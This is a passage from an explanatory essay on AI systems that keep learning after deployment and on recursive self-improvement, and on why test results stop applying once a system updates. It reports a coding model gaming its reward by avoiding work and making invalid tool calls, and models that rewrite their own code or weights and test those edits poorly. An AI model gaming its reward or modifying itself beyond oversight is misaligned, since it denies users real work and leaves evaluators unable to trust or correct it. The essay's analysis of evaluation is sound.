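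Giving Tab a reward of zero for showing nothing is a sensible way to discourage weak suggestions, but it was a loophole when Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Whether a reward encourages good judgement or evasion depends on what people want from the product, and the update rule has no information about that beyond the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people complain when they do not get what they need. They say each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is partly right, since a benchmark produces no complaints. But the argument assumes that complaints affect the reward or reach somebody who can change it, and Cursor caught the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring editing rates. Feedback will also become slower as Composer takes on tasks that last for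 hours.

Cursor distributes the model centrally, so it can presumably return to an earlier version if a new one turns out badly. It is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give it several diverging models to check.

### Networks with fast and slow parts

A language model can also train itself on the text it is reading. In a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, attention layers use every earlier token to produce each new one, so long documents take a lot of computation. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that restricts attention to recent text and stores older material by changing some of its weights at "test time", meaning while people are using it.

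As the model reads, it predicts each token from the text before it and compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next. In the simplest version, it then updates its weights $W$ after every token:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability. This is the same kind of gradient descent that developers use in ordinary training, except that it trains on the user's document.

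Updating after every token proved slow and unstable, so Tandon and colleagues update after each batch of about 1,000 tokens, or about 128 times for a document of 128,000 tokens. They change only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, and each block that changes also contains an extra fixed layer to preserve earlier knowledge. During initial training, they choose starting weights that will work well after these updates. In a small experiment, updating a model without this preparation helped only slightly.

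The main models had 3 billion parameters. They used longer documents about as effectively as a transformer with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens. This is a good result, but it concerns efficient reading more than learning a job over several months.

The feedback needs no human graders, because each prediction is checked against the next token in the text. But it measures only how well the model predicts the text, regardless of the text's quality, so training on a document full of errors makes the model more likely to predict similar errors. The method also trains on the model's own output once there is enough to fill a batch, so a mistake early in a long answer could make similar mistakes more likely later.

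Work in 2026 has mostly reduced the computation these updates need or made them more precise. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) computes the change directly from the prompt and applies it before the model begins to answer. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) processes text in chunks for speed but lets the learning rate vary from token to token within a chunk. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the method retained over 90% accuracy at finding a passkey hidden in texts eight times as long as those used in training. This tests a narrow skill, in models that are small by current standards.

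*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowledge acquired by test-time training disappears when the current text is removed. The next conversation starts again from $W_0$, so the change is very easy to reverse. But this also leaves Patel's complaint unresolved, because a writer who corrects the model on Monday has to correct it again on Tuesday.

Nested Learning, which comes from Google Research, tries to connect temporary and lasting knowledge. A standard transformer has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the layers that hold most of the model's lasting knowledge never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues replace those fixed layers with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Block $\ell$ waits for $C_\ell$ steps and then applies all the corrections from that period together:

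$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}} = \theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{old}} - \sum_{\text{last } C_\ell \text{ steps}} \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error. Suppose three blocks have intervals of 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. While the model reads 4,096 tokens, the fastest block changes 256 times, the middle one 16 times and the slowest once.

A slow block is meant to preserve what a fast one overwrites. In some versions, the slower blocks also help set the starting values of the faster ones, so lost knowledge can return. This should reduce forgetting but cannot rule it out, because the slow blocks also change eventually and have limited capacity.

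Google's demonstration model, Hope, combines these blocks with a smaller memory that learns to link one piece of information to another by comparing its output with a target value. Hope generates the target itself, along with the learning rate and the rate at which old information fades. The parts that generate these values also change as the model reads. In the tyre example, this would be like letting the learner adjust both the reading $y_t$ and the fraction $\eta$.

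Hope therefore comes closer than most systems to changing its own update rule, although it works within an architecture and general procedure that people designed. Initial training shapes the starting values so that the targets are usually helpful. But if the part that generates the targets goes wrong during use, the memory will learn the wrong thing and may learn it too quickly.

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) calls Hope a proof of concept and reports that it predicted text better than standard transformers and several other designs, and did well at finding information in long inputs. In the full paper, a model with Hope's blocks also learned to sort text into a growing number of categories more accurately than the other methods tested.

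Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told an IBM publication that these results suggest spreading updates over several timescales can reduce forgetting, but do not solve it.

How easily people can reverse a change in Hope depends on which part stores it. In one version, the faster blocks reset to their starting values at the end of each text. A change that has reached a slow block lasts longer and mixes with everything else stored there, so the practical way to undo it is to restore a saved copy.

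### Frozen weights with a growing memory

The last design keeps the weights fixed and stores everything new in a separate memory. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) describe this design, which they built for robots in places such as mines and battlefields, where training data are scarce and the robot may have no connection to a data centre. Most of the team works at the company Skylark Labs.

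The memory consists of "competence capsules". Each capsule records a movement, the positions of the relevant objects, the situation in which it applies and a test for success. Before deployment, an operator demonstrates a task, and the system stores each stage as a capsule. When the robot later finds a cup in a different place, it retrieves the closest capsule and shifts or rotates the stored movement to fit, without any retraining.

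The robot creates a new capsule when the frozen model's confidence has fallen below a threshold, the situation lies just inside the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and the robot's sensors confirm that the adapted movement succeeded. The robot then stores that movement as a starting point for later ones, so the range of situations it can handle gradually widens. For example, a vehicle that learned to drive on grass might extend its skill to dense weeds.

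Old capsules fade unless the robot uses them. Each has a persistence value $\kappa$, which the system multiplies at every cycle by a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \gamma\,\kappa$$

Each successful use raises $\kappa$ again, and the system deletes a capsule when $\kappa$ falls below a minimum. If $\gamma$ were 0.99 and the minimum 0.1, for example, a capsule whose $\kappa$ started at 1 would be deleted after 230 cycles without use. The system also merges similar capsules to keep the memory within a fixed size.

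Under these rules, the vehicle in the guidebook's example would not have learned to avoid branches or brown surfaces, because the system stores only successes and getting stuck is a failure. Singh and colleagues place learning from failures in the field and learning entirely new kinds of skill outside the paper's scope.

In the paper's main result, average success on individual skills rose from 74.0% to 87.9% after the robots had worked through a series of varied conditions. Success on complete tasks rose much less, by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points on the five physical platforms. The off-road vehicle, for instance, went from 68.5% to 70.3%. Over three rounds of 30 trials, that is about 1.6 extra successes in 90 attempts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Average accuracy on ten longer missions rose from 70.3% to 80.5%, but the paper doesn't report how many times the robots attempted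 each mission or how the team scored them.

Singh and colleagues warn that these figures measure different things and cannot be combined. Even so, the small gain on complete tasks is a reason to be cautious about the headline figure.

The evidence on forgetting is more persuasive, although it comes only from simulation. After the system adapted to five environments in sequence, its performance on earlier ones had fallen by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points for low-rank adaptation. This fits the design, because writing a capsule does not alter the base model or any other capsule, though merging capsules can still lose detail.

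Adding a capsule should take one pass through the network and one write to memory, which in principle is fast enough to happen while the robot works. Singh and colleagues have not yet measured this in the field. A capsule is easy to delete if someone can identify it, but capsules are harder to separate once the system has merged them. A model with frozen weights and this kind of memory can therefore change more permanently than a model that rewrites its weights during one conversation and then resets them.

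The feedback comes from the robot's own test for success, which the system builds automatically from the original demonstration. The paper does not report how often the test accepts a failure or rejects a success, and it acknowledges that a wrong capsule can persist and be reused. Each new capsule inherits the test of the capsule it came from. If that test wrongly counts a loose grip as a secure one, every capsule that inherits the test will make the same mistake, and each apparent success will help keep those capsules in memory.

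## How online learning differs from recursive self-improvement

The robot that stores competence capsules may hold thousands of them after a year, but it still makes each new one by the rules its designers gave it. It has gained abilities without getting better at learning, so it is not improving recursively. The Department of Defense nevertheless equates online learning with recursive self-improvement, and adds that people sometimes call systems with this capability cognitive systems.

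That usage conflates three kinds of change. In fixed-rule learning, a system changes its parameters or memory, $\theta$, according to $\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$, while the update rule $U$ stays as people designed it. In self-modification, the system also changes $U$ or the program code that carries it out. Successor-building uses AI systems in a laboratory to develop the models that will replace them, and it ends in a new $\theta_0$.

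Most online learning seems to follow a fixed rule. The vehicle in the guidebook's example learns to avoid brown surfaces, but its next mishap will change its weights by the same procedure as the last one. The flight controller raises its gain from 1 to 2 after damage without changing its adaptation law. When Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, engineers at Cursor had to correct the reward because the update rule could not. Of the designs in the previous section, only Google's Hope comes close to changing how it learns while in use.

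The boundary is blurred because a learner might use a fixed formula to adjust the fraction $\eta$ of each error that it corrects, and because every system built so far has some layer that people fixed in place. A tester needs to know how much of the learning procedure can vary and whether anyone can list the possibilities beforehand. If $\eta$ can only move between 0.01 and 0.2, a tester can try both ends and several values in between, but no one can list the possibilities for a system that can freely rewrite its learning code.

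The guidebook does not make clear which kind it means when it describes systems that can "modify their algorithm while deployed", because "algorithm" could refer either to the trained model or to the procedure that trains it. The example of the brown surfaces requires only a change to the trained model, as do drift and catastrophic forgetting, two of the risks that the Department of Defense lists. Its warning that test results are a snapshot therefore holds under either reading. However, a programme manager might take the definition literally and wrongly assume that a test plan for online learning also covers a system that rewrites its own learning code.

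### When gains lead to larger gains

Whether improvement peters out or accelerates depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose a system's first cycle of improvement gains 10 points on some open-ended scale of ability, and each later gain is $k$ times the previous one. After $n$ cycles the total is

$$10\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1})$$

| $k$ | After 3 cycles | After 5 cycles | After 20 cycles | In the long run |
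|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | Approaches 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 41.0 | 87.8 | Approaches 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 200 | Rises by 10 every cycle |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 61.1 | 572.7 | Accelerates |

The learner that estimated wheel slip is an example of $k$ below 1. Suppose there is no noise, the true value is constant, and the estimate starts 200 units too low. With $\eta = 0.05$, the first correction is 10 units, the second 9.5 and the third about 9.0, so $k$ is 0.95 and the total approaches 200, the size of the original gap. With $\eta = 0.5$, the learner closes the gap much sooner, but the total is still 200. If the tyres keep wearing, the learner keeps making corrections, but only to follow the changing true value.

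Gains can grow for a while even under a fixed update rule. For example, a vehicle that learns to cross mud can reach new ground, collect more varied data there and improve faster. Gains can also shrink in a system that modifies itself to get better at improving, because $k$ combines two opposing effects. Suppose each cycle makes a system 20% better at finding improvements, but the improvements that remain yield 30% less for the same effort. Then $k$ is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the total levels off at 62.5 points.

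Measuring $k$ early on is also hard. After three cycles, a process with $k$ at 0.9 and one with $k$ at 1.1 differ by only six points, which noise could easily hide. On a benchmark scored out of 100%, gains have to shrink near the top even if ability keeps growing. The series also counts cycles rather than months, so if $k$ is 1 and each cycle takes half as long as it used to, progress per year doubles even though no cycle gains more than the last.

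### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The idea of a machine that changes itself is as old as the electronic computer. In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing said that letting a machine alter its own instructions would provide a mechanism for learning from experience. He added, as The Rio Times notes, that "this of course does not get us very far".

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

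His argument concerns successor-building and depends on an assumption about $k$. If design is an intellectual activity, a better intellect should be a better designer. But each new design need not be as large an advance as the last, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find, or may need experiments and hardware that take time however clever the designer is. The argument shows how an explosion could happen, but predicting whether one would happen requires measurements that nobody had in 1965.

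Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, worked out a self-modifying version in 2003 and named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises the design as a solver that rewrites its own code once its proof searcher has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility, the average value of the results it can expect. If $u$ is that value, the machine may replace its present program $\theta$ with $\theta'$ only after proving

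$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \theta'] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \theta]$$

from a set of axioms about itself and its surroundings. A vehicle of this kind could not start avoiding brown ground merely because branches had trapped it once. It would have to prove that the new habit would pay off over all its future journeys, and for that it would need axioms about how much brown ground is safe to drive on.

In principle, this rule would remove much of the testers' difficulty. They could check the axioms, the proof system and the definition of utility once, and every later version would then be an improvement by that definition. But the guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, just as the flight controller's stability proof depends on its own assumptions.

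Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why, using the example of giving a programming assistant a new testing tool. Even a tool that seems clearly useful may suit one set-up and confuse the assistant in another, and without restrictive assumptions nobody can prove in advance that it will help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with experiment. Their system consists of coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It starts from one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats this cycle:

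1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system runs the new agent on programming tasks and records its score.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

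Agents with high scores have a better chance of becoming parents, and so do agents with few offspring. A simplified version of the rule divides each agent's score by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has three offspring gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 30, so the system is three times as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent. The archive lets the search return to an agent that looked mediocre but whose design contained an idea worth developing.

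After 80 cycles, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step to review their own work.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, however good the later agents had become. The full system did better. This comparison is more telling than a higher benchmark score alone, which many automated searches can produce. It suggests that improved agents were better at making improvements, which fixed-rule learning does not allow. It does not give a value for $k$, because the gains could have grown or shrunk during the rise from 20% to 50%.

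Much of the system also stayed fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model used for all the self-modification, never changed, and the agents could not alter how the system selects parents or maintains the archive. The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at redesigning itself, which is plausible because redesign is a coding task. The assumption is weaker in the Polyglot experiment, where the agents ran on a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, during the test, so the score measured a combination of code and model that never modified anything. Zhang and colleagues also think it likely that language models were trained on SWE-bench tasks, which makes the absolute scores less informative than comparisons between scores.

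*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* cites two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications is also editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. Clade productivity is closer to what $k$ measures than an agent's own score is. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. In that respect, it is closer to the guidebook's vehicle than the Darwin Gödel Machine is, since the latter's failed offspring are never deployed.

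### Models that change their own weights

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code around a language model. Other researchers have tried to let the model change its own parameters. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in June 2025, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. SEAL falls between fixed-rule learning and self-modification because the model chooses what it learns from, which can matter a great deal, but ordinary gradient descent still updates the weights.

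Fan and colleagues' November 2026 experiment went further, because the 27-billion-parameter model wrote the new weights itself. Each session began with a diagnosis of the model's failures on practice problems. The model could then run code on its weights up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. The researchers' software tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model had not been able to use, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

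In three of the eight sessions, the model rejected every edit it tried. In two more it withdrew its edit after the final check showed a gain of only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. It submitted edits in the other three sessions:

| Session | Accuracy on 490 new problems (originally 57.2%) | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | 61.3% | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
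| 8 | 63.8% | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. The results did arrive in rising order, but that does not show that gains accumulated. Each session restarted from the original weights with a new random seed, so each submitted edit replaced the previous one. In reverse order, the same edits would have taken the model from 63.8% down to 57.8%. Three unrelated results fall into rising order one time in six. The experiment measured the first gain in the series several times and never the second, so it provides no estimate of $k$. Fan and colleagues suggest as future work that an edited model could run the next session.

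The edits also seem to have reduced a particular fault. The best one raised a single setting by the same amount in 48 of the network's layers. According to the model's own account, this made those layers forget faster, so long chains of reasoning got stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of space before reaching a conclusion fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That is useful, but later edits of this sort would have less to fix because the model already gets stuck less often.

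A related experiment supports this reading. The Rio Times reports that Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights, which raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

In Fan and colleagues' paper, the 9-billion-parameter model that reduced its own accuracy to zero had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss. In another task, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with noise, and the undamaged model had to repair it. The model correctly identified the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. But it also changed 19 healthy parts. When the researchers applied only the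 change to the damaged part, accuracy reached 55.0%. The model's own tests correctly showed that the whole repair was better than no repair, but they did not show that most of it did harm.

### AI systems that help build their successors

The term recursive self-improvement now mostly refers to work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, applies it to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, defines it more loosely as AI helping to train later systems so effectively that progress accelerates sharply. A company might meet the second definition long before the first, because the second allows people to remain in charge throughout.

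Neither definition requires the deployed model to learn from use. For example, Claude can write code for the next Claude model while its own weights stay fixed. The guidebook is therefore wrong to equate online learning with recursive self-improvement, since most online learning is not recursive and the work closest to recursive self-improvement mostly happens without it.

Anthropic has tried to measure how far this has gone, and reports in *When AI builds itself* that, according to its internal data, its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is not a measure of progress, because engineers could ship eight times as much and still improve the next model only a little faster if writing code was not what held them up.

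An outside estimate of progress followed in November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement, a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without that help, instead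 of doubling.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must rely on METR's judgement. METR has at least been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's own report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence.

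A doubled pace is still short of a self-sustaining loop. Researchers at Anthropic mainly use the models as assistants and remain in control of the work, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. A single doubling is also weak evidence about $k$, because a very good tool can double the pace once and then add no further speedup. For the loop to sustain itself, each new model would have to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next advance.

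Individual gains can be much larger than company-wide gains, which is a reason to doubt that this will happen automatically. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole might be only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%, perhaps because it consists of waiting for training runs. The work then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Even if the assisted part became instantaneous, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast.

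METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. That counts against a reassuring reading of the arithmetic, though Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but such an extrapolation assumes the value of $k$ that it would need to establish.

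Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026 and said in an amended filing that it might soon reach its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI. According to UA.News, the statement concerns future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data and acknowledged that it had not always recognised past accelerations immediately. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company appears to have crossed the threshold already.

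The filing is unusual evidence because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors, whether by overstatement or understatement. It is also a commercial document, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. The evidence so far shows that AI assistance has probably helped one company build successor models faster. Nobody has shown that the process would continue without people, or that its gains are growing from one cycle to the next.

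### What testers have to examine

Some testing problems arise however a system changes, while others depend on whether the thing that produces new versions changes too.

| Problem for testers | Fixed-rule learning | Self-modification | Successor-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results describe only the version tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading feedback can make the next version worse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
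| A new version can act before anyone tests it | Yes, if it learns in use | Yes, if it changes in use | Only if developers skip the test |
| A study of how the system learns goes out of date | No, while the rule and the kind of data stay the same | Yes | Yes |
| A flaw can spread to whatever makes or checks later versions | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

When the learning rule is fixed, testers can study how a vehicle learns as well as how it performs. They could put a thousand simulated copies of the vehicle through different mishaps and record how often a single mishap leads to a bad habit. The vehicle's later performance would remain uncertain, but what testers found about its learning would stay useful as long as the vehicle met similar conditions.

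Self-modification takes away that second kind of evidence. Suppose testers establish that a vehicle corrects 5% of each error in its estimate of wheel slip, so a reading that is 10 units too high shifts the estimate by half a unit. During a week of fast-changing weather, the vehicle raises the fraction to 50%. The change does not immediately affect its estimate or its driving, so an ordinary performance test would find no difference. But the same faulty reading would now shift the estimate by five units. To notice the danger, testers would have to know that the update rule had changed and examine it again.

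In successor-building, the rule is a whole laboratory's methods, including code and tests that earlier models helped write. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that models could reproduce their flaws in later models, where the flaws would be hard to detect or fix. For example, a model that misses a certain kind of error in its own work may also fail to test its successor for it. The successor could then pass those tests and still make the same kind of error.

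A successor stays the same while testers examine it, whereas a vehicle learning in a wood may change. But testers may not have enough time to examine each successor. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A laboratory that needs eight weeks to evaluate a model can keep up when a new one is ready every four months. If the interval falls to six weeks, it has to evaluate more than one at once, test each one less thoroughly, or make the researchers wait.

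## Why a test result covers only the version tested

Even with unlimited testing time, a team could not tell from the results alone how a learning vehicle will perform after its next update. Ordinary statistics do work well for a frozen vehicle, which no longer learns.

### What a clean test proves about a frozen system

Suppose testers send a frozen vehicle on $n$ drives. Each drive has the same unknown probability $p$ of failure, and no drive affects another. The probability that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the testers look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

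$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 drives without a failure, the testers can use the statistical rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails on fewer than 0.1% of drives.

The 95% confidence level describes the test method. A vehicle that fails on 0.1% of drives would complete 3,000 drives without a failure about one time in 20, and one that fails on 0.2% would do so about one time in 400. The probability that this particular vehicle fails on less than 0.1% of drives also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

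The claim about future drives assumes that both the system and its operating conditions stay the same. The system must stay the same so that every drive measures the same $p$ and the vehicle keeps that $p$ after the test. The conditions matter too, because if all 3,000 drives took place on dry roads in summer, they are poor evidence about drives in January. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate it from tests in a different one.

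The calculation also assumes that the drives are independent, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops deliberately pessimistic estimates that do not need this assumption. The first assumption, that $p$ is constant, is harder to remove. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure, but it models failures as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with the same $p$.

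*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions earlier work on what happens when one of the two assumptions fails, because either a new system replaces an old one in the same environment or a system moves to a new environment. A vehicle that learns in the field can violate both assumptions at once.

### The limits of testing very reliable software

A failure rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for a vehicle that carries supplies, but not for the controls of an airliner. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so testers with one copy should expect to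 wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should expect to wait 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by starting with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. If the software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, this observer should put the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours at

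$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours first.

Littlewood and Strigini also noted that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, and they called the possible loss of reliability "unbounded". The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A learning algorithm's update raises the same difficulty, but without a programmer who knows what the change is supposed to do.

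Butler and Finelli discuss in a footnote a $p$ that changes during the mission. Testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each moment in its mission and test it there, which takes even more work than testing with a constant $p$. Butler and Finelli had already found the constant case intractable, so they thought it unrealistic to expect the changing case to be tractable. A learning vehicle is even harder to test, because its state after a month depends on what it encounters during that month.

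These results concern extreme reliability, but many learning systems need much less. Looking back on their work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for. The 3,000 drives needed to show a failure rate of 0.1% are quite affordable. Even then, the result applies only to $\theta_0$, the version tested.

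### The missing premise

Let $p_t$ be the failure probability of $\theta_t$, the version after $t$ updates. The 3,000 clean drives put an upper limit on $p_0$, but they limit $p_{50}$ only if the testers can add a premise that connects $\theta_{50}$ to $\theta_0$.

One such premise limits how far behaviour can change. If each update can raise the failure probability by at most $\delta$, then

$$p_t \le p_0 + t\,\delta$$

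With $\delta$ at 0.01 percentage points, the limit after 50 updates is 0.1% + 50 × 0.01%, or 0.6%. The limit rises because the testers know less about the version now on the road, even though the vehicle may well have improved.

This means the test result is valid for only a limited number of updates. If the army will accept a failure rate of at most 0.2%, the evidence lasts for ten updates, which is two days for a vehicle that updates five times a day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes something similar for language models. Developers would have to keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators examined, and evaluators would test it again if it moved too far. One bad update can suddenly make a test result worthless, so the post is too reassuring when it also describes an evaluation of a learning model as having a half-life, which implies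 a known rate of decay.

A value for $\delta$ is hard to justify. Testers could run the old and new versions on the same cases and count how often they behave differently. By the rule of three, they would need 30,000 cases with no differences to put the rate of disagreement below 0.01%. That is ten times as many cases as the original test, although each one takes less work because nobody has to judge which version was right. A limit on change is therefore most useful when it follows from the system's design.

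The other possible premise is a guarantee about the update rule. It would keep the failure probability below some acceptable level $p_{\max}$ whatever the vehicle experiences, within reason:

$$p_t \le p_{\max} \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every plausible data stream } D_0, \dots, D_{t-1}$$

A stronger guarantee about a system's behavior usually leaves the system less room to learn. The two-parameter vehicle from the first section is a simple example. It scored a dirt track at 2 plus the brownness parameter and a field of rubble at 4, and took whichever scored lower. If the designers cap the brownness parameter at 1.9, no series of mishaps can make the vehicle choose the rubble over that track. But the vehicle then cannot learn to take the rubble if an enemy mines the brown tracks.

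The stability proof for the adaptive flight controller is a guarantee of this kind, and it held only while the aircraft behaved as the equations described. For the vehicle, a guarantee limited to "plausible" experiences may not be enough, because an enemy has every reason to supply ones the designers thought implausible.

Testers can also gather statistical evidence about the update rule by making each trial a whole deployment. Suppose they simulate 3,000 ten-day deployments with 50 updates each, all starting from $\theta_0$. If none includes a dangerous failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such deployments would include one. The rule of three applies again because every trial begins with the same version and the same update rule. This takes 30,000 simulated vehicle-days and gives no evidence about what happens after day ten. The simulated experiences also have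 to resemble real ones in both kind and order.

Engineers already use a version of the first premise when they replace one part of a larger system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that record the conditions under which a component should work and the properties its outputs should have. If engineers can show that a new component meets the same contracts, they may not have to repeat other verification work. This is sensible, but a contract covers only what somebody thought to write down. The vehicle that avoids brown surfaces could satisfy a contract to stay on the map and never hit anything, and still fail to reach its destination.

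### Why small updates are not enough

A test result may not hold after even a small update, because the size of a change in the parameters does not reliably predict the size of the change in behaviour. Raising the brownness parameter from 0 to 1.9 leaves the vehicle on the dirt track, because the track still scores less than 4. Raising it from 1.99 to 2.01 sends the vehicle into the rubble at every junction where it faces the same choice.

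Small weight changes can also add up across a large network. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1 and each weight rises by 0.001, its output rises by 1. Changing only a tiny part of a model's weights can greatly affect its behaviour. In the MIT experiment described earlier, a deliberate edit of this kind greatly raised a small model's maths score.

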